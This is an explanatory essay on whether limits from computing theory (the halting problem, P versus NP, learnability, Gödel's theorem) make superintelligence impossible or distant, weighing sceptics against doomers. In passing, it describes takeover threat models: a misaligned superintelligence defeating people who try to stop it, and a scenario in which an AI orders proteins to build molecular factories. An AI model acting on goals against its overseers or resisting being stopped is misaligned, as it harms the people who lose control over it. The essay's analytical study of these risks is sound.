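# Computational limits and superintelligence: how to judge arguments that it is infeasible or far off

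## The dispute and the computing theory it uses

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also applies it to biological intellects. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but does nothing else is not a superintelligence. A machine might still qualify if it outdid the best scientists, engineers and negotiators but lost to children at a few odd puzzles.

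In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how such a machine could lead to machines far more intelligent than people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. This loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, is called an intelligence explosion. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

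The claim about existential risk comes from that proviso. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. "Doomers", a label that some of them accept and others resent, think a superintelligence would probably cause one. Broadly, they expect it to act on goals that its makers failed to match to human ones, and to be capable enough to defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

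Sceptics argue that superintelligence is impossible, tightly bounded in power, or far off, and some base their case on the theory of computation. A computational limit could matter in three ways. If minds do something that no machine can do, there will be no superintelligence. If each improvement to a machine requires solving a harder problem than the last, an intelligence explosion may die out. And if outmanoeuvring humanity takes more computation than the universe allows, a superintelligence might exist but be unable to do it.

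In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) raised the second worry, arguing that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with algorithms whose computing needs grow faster still, and that no improvement can make an undecidable problem decidable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, was arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence, and still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He conceded that much of the theory concerns worst cases, while much of AI relies on rules of thumb that work well in practice.

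### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device simple enough to reason about. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the device's current state and the symbol the head reads, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. For example, to add one to a binary number, the head starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

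With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can compute anything a laptop can. The Church-Turing thesis is the broader claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove it, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. The evidence is that every serious attempt to define the idea, starting with those Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made at about the same time, has led to the same set of computable functions. Quantum computers can't compute anything outside this set, since an ordinary machine can simulate them, though perhaps enormously more slowly. A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves it for all inputs, however long it runs. An AI system running on chips is a program, so it can't solve such a problem for all inputs either.

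The standard example is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no program can tell them apart in every case. The proof relies only on the fact that a program is text, so one program can take another, or itself, as input.

1. Suppose that somebody has written such a program, H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes. It prints "yes" if P halts on that input and "no" if P runs forever.
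2. Use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops.
3. Now run D on the text of D.
4. If D halts, then H must have printed "yes", and in that case D loops forever. If D loops forever, then H must have printed "no", and in that case D halts. Both possibilities contradict themselves.
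5. Anyone who had H could write D in a few lines. So H cannot exist.

The proof rules out a program that can correctly tell whether *every* program halts. A program could still answer correctly for millions of programs and print "don't know" for the rest, and programmers routinely prove that particular pieces of code finish. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it has repeated one and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable in principle for real hardware, but the size of 2^m is an obstacle in practice.

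Still, even fairly small machines can be impossible to settle. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine with two symbols can run on a blank tape before halting. In 2016 Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine BB(8000). Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* that a run of AI-assisted improvements followed in autumn 2026, the latest of which, by Elliot Glazer, lowered the figure to BB(230). So there is a machine with 230 states whose halting ordinary mathematics cannot settle. Researchers build such machines deliberately, typically to search for a contradiction in the axioms.

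Rice's theorem generalises the result. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Arguments that it is impossible to verify or contain a smarter machine rely heavily on this theorem.

### Growth of cost

A problem can be computable in principle but take too many steps to solve in practice. Computer scientists classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is exponential if each extra unit of size multiplies the number of steps. For example, a program that tries every setting of n on-off switches has 2^n settings to try, so each added switch doubles the work.

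The table assumes 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, except in the fourth column, where the computer is a thousand times faster.

| Switches (n) | n³ steps | 2^n steps | 2^n steps, 1,000 times faster | 2^(n/2) steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 trillionths of a second | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 thousandths of a second | 1 billionth of a second |
| 70 | 0.3 trillionths of a second | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 34 billionths of a second |
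| 80 | 0.5 trillionths of a second | 14 days | 20 minutes | 1 millionth of a second |
| 90 | 0.7 trillionths of a second | 39 years | 14 days | 35 millionths of a second |
| 100 | 1 trillionth of a second | 40,000 years | 40 years | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 120 | 1.7 trillionths of a second | 42 billion years | 42 million years | 1.2 seconds |

A thousand is about 2^10, so the faster computer handles only about 10 more switches in the same time. Most arguments that better hardware cannot make an exponential search feasible rely on this fact. With an n³ algorithm, the same upgrade would multiply the feasible size by ten.

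As the last column shows, a better method that halves the exponent doubles the problem size we can handle without new hardware, so 120 switches take as long as 60 did. Quoting 2^n as the number of steps a problem requires assumes that nobody will find a better method than trying every possibility. A polynomial algorithm can also be too slow to use. One that takes n^100 steps would need 40,000 years on an input of size 2.

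### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a large Sudoku grid may be laborious to fill in, but a finished one is quick to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, so that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve.

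Satisfiability, or SAT, is the central problem in NP. The input is a list of conditions on switches, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off", and the question is whether the switches can be set to meet them all. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition mentions at most three switches.

Other problems can be turned into SAT by a translation called a reduction. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Each region gets three switches, for red, green and blue, and a condition that at least one of them is on. Each border gets three conditions: the two neighbours are not both red, not both green and not both blue. The map has a valid colouring exactly when all the conditions can be met together. SAT is therefore at least as hard as map-colouring, because any fast method for SAT would also colour maps fast.

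In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP reduces to SAT in polynomial time. A problem to which every NP problem reduces in this way is NP-hard, and if it also lies in NP it is NP-complete. Thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all.

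The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. To show that a task is hard, one has to turn a known hard problem into the task. Turning the task into a hard problem doesn't show this, since addition can be rewritten as a SAT problem and addition is easy. Even a correct reduction guarantees hard instances only among those that encode the hard problem, and these may look nothing like the instances that come up in practice.

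Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) noted in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that NP-complete problems are equivalent as far as polynomial time goes, but the time needed to solve them exactly in the worst case varies widely.

### Worst cases and good-enough answers

NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case, on the hardest inputs of a given size. Typical inputs can be easier, and SAT is the best-known example. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. Williams (2024) observed in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that these solvers often run very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances take exponential time.

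The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. It is NP-hard, and the number of possible trips through 24,978 places has about 99,000 digits. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers solved it for a Swedish map of that size. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597. By June other computations had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the shortest possible. Researchers finished proving that it was the shortest in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

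The Swedish case was solved exactly despite its astronomical number of tours, because the methods ruled out vast families of tours without checking each one. Nearly all the practical value was available on the first day. Someone who needs a good route, or a good plan of any kind, can often find one long before anybody can prove that nothing better exists.

A major result of 2026 strengthened the known limits on approximation. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checked version, of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at some large prime. According to an abstract by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, which Aaronson posted, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even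 1% is NP-hard. For many optimisation problems, this means that doing slightly better than the best standard approximation is as hard as solving them exactly. An approximate solution can therefore be easy to find or as hard to find as an exact one, depending on the problem and the accuracy required. These hardness results again concern worst cases.

### Whether P equals NP

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, 88% of respondents and 99% of the experts among them took that view, according to a Slovak blog post that cites the poll at second hand (Forgacs, *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta*). The main reason is that decades of searching have produced no fast algorithm for any of the thousands of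 NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for just one would show that P equals NP.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. A proof is difficult because it must rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including strange ones that don't resemble a search, as Lance Fortnow explained in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026). Fortnow did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines.

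AI systems then settled several related questions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P≠NP, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. According to Aaronson, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√(log n)) steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that a slightly weaker bound has been checked by computer, and that bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

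The algorithm is still far from polynomial and has no practical value. For a million switches, √(log n) is only about 4, and large constant factors outweigh the saving. Anthropic announced its own 3-SAT algorithm at the same time. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than brute force only above 10^10000 variables. But any argument that relies on 3-SAT taking fully exponential time now has a false premise.

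A month later, new results pointed the other way, towards hardness. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP≠VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P≠NP. The proofs are about the permanent of an n-by-n grid of numbers, which is calculated by taking every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries picked, and adding up the products. They show that computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of n. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this the year's most important result in the field and explained why P versus NP remains open. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so the limit may not apply to them.

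Experts now disagree about how close anyone is to settling whether P equals NP. On 24 November Fortnow still judged the question "far out of reach". The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, for the first time expected a proof of P≠NP before long. People also keep claiming to have settled the question. On 5 December *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the proof's computer-checked theorems were valid but did not imply P = NP.

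We would learn less about practice from settling whether P equals NP than people tend to suppose. If P≠NP, the time needed to solve NP-complete problems grows faster than any fixed power of the input size n, but that alone doesn't let anyone work out how long a particular problem of a given size will take. Basu and Sabin pointed out that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily supply an algorithm fast enough to use.

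### Learning from examples

Modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities from data, so the dispute also uses the theory of learning. The standard definition of learnability goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, and researchers now call it "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A learner sees random examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. The class is learnable if, for every rule in it, a learner with a feasible number of examples and a feasible amount of time can find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new cases.

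The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The class's VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. To get the error down to a fraction ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples in the worst case. For example, suppose a rule turns the settings of 100 switches into a yes or a no. If the rule can be anything, d is 2^100 and learning is infeasible, because each example reveals only one entry in a table of 2^100. If the rule is a weighted vote of the switches, d is 101, and about 10,000 examples will bring the error down to 1%.

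The VC dimension of neural networks grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters, which now runs to billions or more, yet they do well with far fewer distinct examples than the bound would suggest. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, explains that the bound covers a whole class of rules, whereas training tends to settle on simple rules in that class.

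Even with enough examples, finding a hidden rule can take too long. For example, the rule might be the first bit that a modern cipher outputs under an unknown 128-bit key. There are 2^128 candidate rules, and fewer than 10,000 examples are enough to identify one that is 99% accurate. But testing every key at 10^18 keys a second would take about ten trillion years, and no published attack is much faster.

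This second kind of infeasibility is related to whether P equals NP. Checking whether a proposed rule fits the examples is quick, so if P equalled NP, finding one that fits would also take only polynomial time. Any proof that a class of easily computed rules takes too long to learn, even from enough examples, must therefore assume or prove that P≠NP.

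## Finding the premise that is in dispute

Arguments that superintelligence is infeasible or far off draw on every part of this theory, and two that sound alike may have little in common. The first step in judging one is to classify it by the limit it relies on and by its conclusion.

### The limit an argument invokes

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes five reasons for thinking that language models cannot match human language. Language models are the systems behind chatbots, and they write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The last column lists what each reason leaves open even if it is correct.

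| Limit | Claim about human-level language | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Devices that compute more than Turing machines, if any are possible |
| Intractable | A Turing machine could produce it, but only at an infeasible cost | Easier or approximate versions of the task |
| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Other data, other designs, other ways of finding the program |
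| Too little capacity | No language model can represent it, whatever its training | Any other design |
| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation at all | A machine that has the same effects on the world anyway |

It can be hard to tell an argument's type from its wording. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and Guerzhoy reads the phrase as a comparison with n-gram models, an older technique that picks each word based on the few words before it. An n-gram model with a fixed window can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because some of the digits it needs fall outside the window. If language models worked the same way, they would have too little capacity. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question becomes whether training would find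 the right one, which is a matter of learnability. Guerzhoy found that a surprisingly large number of the arguments depend on learnability, including some that seem to be about computability or capacity.

Guerzhoy also separates the claim that a problem is intractable, which needs a proof, from the conjecture that it may be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about the frame problem is a conjecture of this kind. The frame problem is to work out what an action leaves unchanged. It is intractable in general, but Fodor didn't claim that people always solve it exactly, so it isn't clear that a machine would have to.

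Guerzhoy writes about human-level language, which must be physically possible because people produce it. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so human brains are not a counterexample to the claim that human ability is close to a ceiling. Arguments about superintelligence also use limits outside the five types, such as the speed of light or shrinking returns to self-improvement.

### The conclusion it draws

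Some sceptics conclude that a superintelligence cannot exist. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people's general abilities, is impossible, because it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. If they are right, the existential risk from superintelligence is zero.

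Other arguments conclude only that known methods cannot build a superintelligence. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that machine learning can't feasibly produce human-like AI. Even if they are right, somebody might find a different method that works, and the danger would then return.

A third group accepts that machines could become smarter than humans but denies that they would be far more capable than us. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who taught at Singularity University, argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the first such machine would still be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people who helped build it, taken together. He expected it to get good job offers from large organisations, not to take over the world.

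The mildest conclusion is that superintelligence will take a long time. Naam also drew this conclusion, partly because companies had little incentive to build a machine with a will of its own, such as a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. Naam thought that very little work on human-like AI was under way as a result, and that the most successful AI of the time was probably Google Search. The premise that few people are working on human-like AI no longer holds. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

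A common mistake is to establish one of these conclusions and claim a stronger one. A proof that language models can't learn some skill from text doesn't show that no machine can have it. A theorem about computational complexity can't show by itself that superintelligence is far off. To get a date, a sceptic must also estimate how much computation the task needs and how quickly computers and algorithms are improving.

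### What both sides accept

Most sceptics who argue from computational limits share five assumptions with most doomers: minds are physical, the Church-Turing thesis holds, P≠NP, physics limits every computer, and no machine is omnipotent. A few people on each side reject one of these, and finding that out early saves time.

Naam wrote that "nothing about neuroscience, computation, or philosophy prevents" digital minds, since minds are what brains do and brains are matter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known doomer, reasoned similarly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that even if self-improvement fizzles out, a machine at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann is possible, because von Neumann was physically possible.

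Landgrebe and Smith don't accept that a brain must be computable because it is physical. The Church-Turing thesis, in its usual form, concerns step-by-step procedures. To conclude from this that a computer could do whatever a brain does, one also has to assume that a Turing machine can simulate the physics of the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that assumption. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose suggests that human thought may be computation of some sort, but not a sort that a Turing machine can carry out.

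Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and an AI doomer, also weakens this premise. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies to Walsh's case against runaway growth. He agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable but points out that a machine need not solve them to be superintelligent. He adds that machines might avoid most limits from complexity theory by switching to quantum computing or to some undiscovered form of hypercomputation, which means computing what no Turing machine can. Quantum computers aren't hypercomputers, and nobody has built a hypercomputer or knows how to. The first reply is much stronger because it works even if Walsh is right about every theorem.

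*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a sceptical essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed, rests on the belief that P≠NP. Yampolskiy had made the same assumption and concluded that some kinds of problem will only ever have approximate solutions. Guerzhoy is warier of assuming it in an argument about human-level abilities. Suppose that a physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language, and that producing such organisms is intractable if P≠NP. Then either P equals NP or evolution was exponentially lucky. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P≠NP than believe in that much luck, and so thinks that a sceptic who regards minds as physical may be begging the question by assuming P≠NP. It is easier to reject the claim that producing such organisms is intractable. Intractability is about how the computation required grows over larger and larger cases, whereas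 evolution had to produce one kind of brain and had billions of years to do it.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book supplied much of the doomers' case, argued in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* that the physical limit on information processing in machines lies far beyond that of biological tissue. Yampolskiy lists limits from the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity, but also speculates that physical constants might change over time, a possibility few people on either side would want to rely on.

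Pebblebed complained that people who worry about superintelligence usually "grant it godlike computational powers up front", and replied that there are no gods, "even in the pure land of bits". That isn't what the leading doomers have written about computation. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that even a civilisation spanning a galaxy probably couldn't predict the Busy Beaver numbers very far. He called this limit "not very limiting", because nobody needs those numbers to invent powerful technologies. Genewein and colleagues, who are not sceptics about superintelligence, wrote that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that we can't assume it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

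Pebblebed's complaint is stronger against particular scenarios. In one of Yudkowsky's, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. The scenario assumes that every problem along the way has a feasible solution, and a sceptic may reasonably ask for evidence that each one does.

### What divides them

One disagreement is about how far above human ability the limits lie. Walsh saw no reason to think human intelligence is at or near a limit, but equally little reason to think any limit is far above it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that the limits are very far above it. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they accept that AI will meet limits and bottlenecks, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power.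 But they deny that AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range".

Their most concrete evidence is about speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement, they suppose that reproducing one firing of a neuron takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. At a billion switches a second, that would allow a million firings a second, 10,000 times a neuron's rate. They don't offer this as an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's book, which adds that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Digital agents can also copy themselves, and the copies can share what they learn.

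Walsh objected that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that an Intel 286, a 1980s chip, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it were faster. Speed gives the chip a new ability because it already has the right program, but speed wouldn't supply the program the dog lacks. So the speed figures are good evidence that a machine with human-level methods could think far faster than people, and weaker evidence that it could think of things no person ever would.

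Evidence about the quality of thought has to come from elsewhere, and Bostrom looks to human ancestry. About 250,000 generations separate people from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Bostrom reasons that the changes to the brain in that time must have been fairly minor, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, yet they made the difference between broken-off branches and intercontinental missiles. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Alex Towell, quotes a different view from the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, so that beyond some point the gains are marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single number like height but thinks the rest of Chollet's view is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right that there is an optimum, one would still have to show that human minds are already close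 to it.

Another disagreement is about how fast returns shrink. Walsh supposed that each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before. Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on of the starting level never add up to more than 100%, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without limit. The sum grows slowly, though, needing 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a hard ceiling, with endless slow growth, and with an explosion if the machine also works faster at every step. Estimates of the rate differ, and its exact value matters. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, improving software sets off an explosion only if a measure of returns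 to research is greater than 1.

The two sides also differ on how much of an advantage an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason it might not. More computation helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but much less with predicting societies, markets or the weather, where chance and missing information make the future uncertain for any predictor.

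That is a good argument against omniscience, but it doesn't settle who would win a conflict. Both sides would face the same uncertain world, and a superintelligence would only have to predict and plan better than its human opponents. Some useful problems, such as finding a flaw in software, may also be well-structured.

### Whether intelligence is measurable

Many sceptics think the whole dispute rests on an undefined word. According to Pebblebed, "intelligence" is not a technical term that anyone can prove theorems about or calculate bounds on, whereas computational hardness has an exact meaning that applies to every possible program. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) compared intelligence with precision in machining. People used tools to make more precise tools until the tools far exceeded human precision, though physics limited how far this could go. Engineers could track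 that progress because they define precision by the tolerance of the finished part. Bostrom's book has no such definition of intelligence.

Walsh pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale, and neither does the sceptic's claim that it will grow only logarithmically with effort.

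Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the danger doesn't depend on a definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they point out that a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry, and that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over the past thirty years while chimpanzees have won none. They don't need a single score for intelligence either. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they write that neither of two sisters is clearly smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but that it is silly to call them equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. The definition of superintelligence used here also compares performance across tasks.

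Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that the system ranks highly. The chess computer Deep Blue steered games towards its own victory but could do nothing else, while a human engineer can look at a beehive and a beaver's dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky and Soares now speak of prediction and steering, and at least the prediction part can be measured. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that developers train AI systems with a score based on the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave the true outcome 50% loses one point, one who gave it 25% loses two, and one who gave it 1% loses nearly seven.

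*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, objected that markets also predict and steer, so this definition would count them as intelligent too. The objection is fair if the aim is to say what a mind is, but it matters less if the aim is to list abilities that could make a machine dangerous.

Chollet raised a deeper worry, that general intelligence doesn't exist. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers with an example about coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another is still one half, and no method of prediction does better than guessing. But in our world some sequences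 are more likely than others, so a thousand heads in a row is strong evidence of a biased coin.

In a world with patterns, some prediction methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M+1)/(M+N+2) after M heads and N tails, soon does almost as well with that coin and also adapts to coins with any other bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of the flips are heads. We can therefore rank these methods by generality without giving any of them an IQ. This refutes the claim that "more general" is meaningless, though it doesn't show how much more general than people a method could be.

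Most of the dispute doesn't require a measure of intelligence. But anyone who argues about the speed of an intelligence explosion needs one, and should say what quantity is growing and how they measure it.

### Five checks

The following questions apply to any argument from computational limits.

1. Is the formal problem the one the machine must solve? Yudkowsky criticised a definition by Matt Mahoney on which a program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises. This is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. Suppose that a program runs for t steps without any outside input or randomness. Anyone can reproduce the result from the original program and the number t, and writing down t takes only about log₂ t binary digits. By this measure a trillion steps of self-improvement add about 40 digits, which is next to nothing. The mathematics is right, but Go shows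 that the measure is the wrong one. AlphaGo Zero, a program by DeepMind, started with no human games and played against itself for three days, after which it was far better than any person. Apart from the random numbers it used, its Kolmogorov complexity hardly rose.

2. Is the bound about the worst case, or about exact answers? Naam noted that the equation governing atoms and molecules is so expensive to solve exactly, for more than a few electrons, that nobody bothers. Chemists use approximations, which are much faster but can be wrong. A sceptic then has to show that the approximations are too poor for the purpose in question. Walsh rightly points out that approximations have limits as well. The theory also bears directly on some tasks where an opponent chooses the problem, as in code-breaking. But P≠NP alone wouldn't make a cipher safe, since that requires problems that are hard in nearly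 every case and not only in the worst.

3. Does the argument also rule out brains or existing systems? *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) derives limits on language models from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. It also concedes that the same limits apply to human reasoning, if we model it as such a system. A limit that binds both equally gives no reason to think that people will stay ahead. Existing machines are a second test. Anyone who argues that programs can't produce deep new mathematics has to explain the AI-generated proofs of 2026. An argument can survive the comparison with brains if it concerns only how we might build a machine, because evolution took billions of years over brains and a company has much less time.

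4. Which premises are unproved? Arguments about cost and learnability usually assume that P≠NP, and often the stronger claim that even algorithms that make random choices can't solve NP-complete problems quickly. Experts have good reasons for believing both. But arguments could also rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026, when a computer-checked proof showed it to be false. It is therefore worth asking what would be left of an argument if its premise failed. Premises about the world, such as Naam's about incentives, can fail just as easily and deserve the same treatment.

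5. Does "bounded" imply "harmless"? Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers solved completely in 2007. A program can now play it perfectly, so no amount of extra intelligence would improve its play. It is as bounded as a player can be, and no human will ever beat it. Noughts and crosses also has a perfect strategy, but any child can learn it, so there a perfect machine has no advantage over us. A ceiling protects people only to the extent that they are already close to it.

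## Arguments that no program could match a human mind

The strongest sceptical conclusion is that no program could ever match a human mind, however fast the computer. Anyone who could establish this wouldn't need estimates about hardware or rates of progress. One well-known argument for it starts from a theorem in logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A more recent one starts from the claim that minds are too complex to model mathematically.

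### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and that statement's negation. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic. G amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system could prove G, it could use that proof to prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

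From this Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. John Lucas, a British philosopher, argued as follows.

1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules. The arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement that it cannot prove. So the machine can't produce this statement as true.
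3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
5. The same goes for every machine. If an engineer adds the Gödel statement to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel statement.

An engineer could also program the machine to keep adding its own Gödel statements as axioms forever. Lucas replied that some finite rule must generate them, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel statement that it can't prove.

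Even if every step of Lucas's argument is right, it does little against superintelligence. Lucas accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects, and called the question it could not answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He was arguing that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better. He also allowed that a complicated enough construction might begin to have a mind of its own, and said he would then no longer call it a machine. Changing the name would not remove worries about what it might do.

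### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Most critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude from it that the Gödel statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent.

People know, or at least have good reasons to believe, that simple systems are consistent. But a machine can have the same reasons. Standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so a machine that works in set theory can prove the Gödel statement of arithmetic. People would have a special advantage only if they could know that the system capturing all their reasoning is consistent. That system might be as complicated as the brain, and Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, saw no reason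 to think we could tell whether it is consistent by inspecting it.

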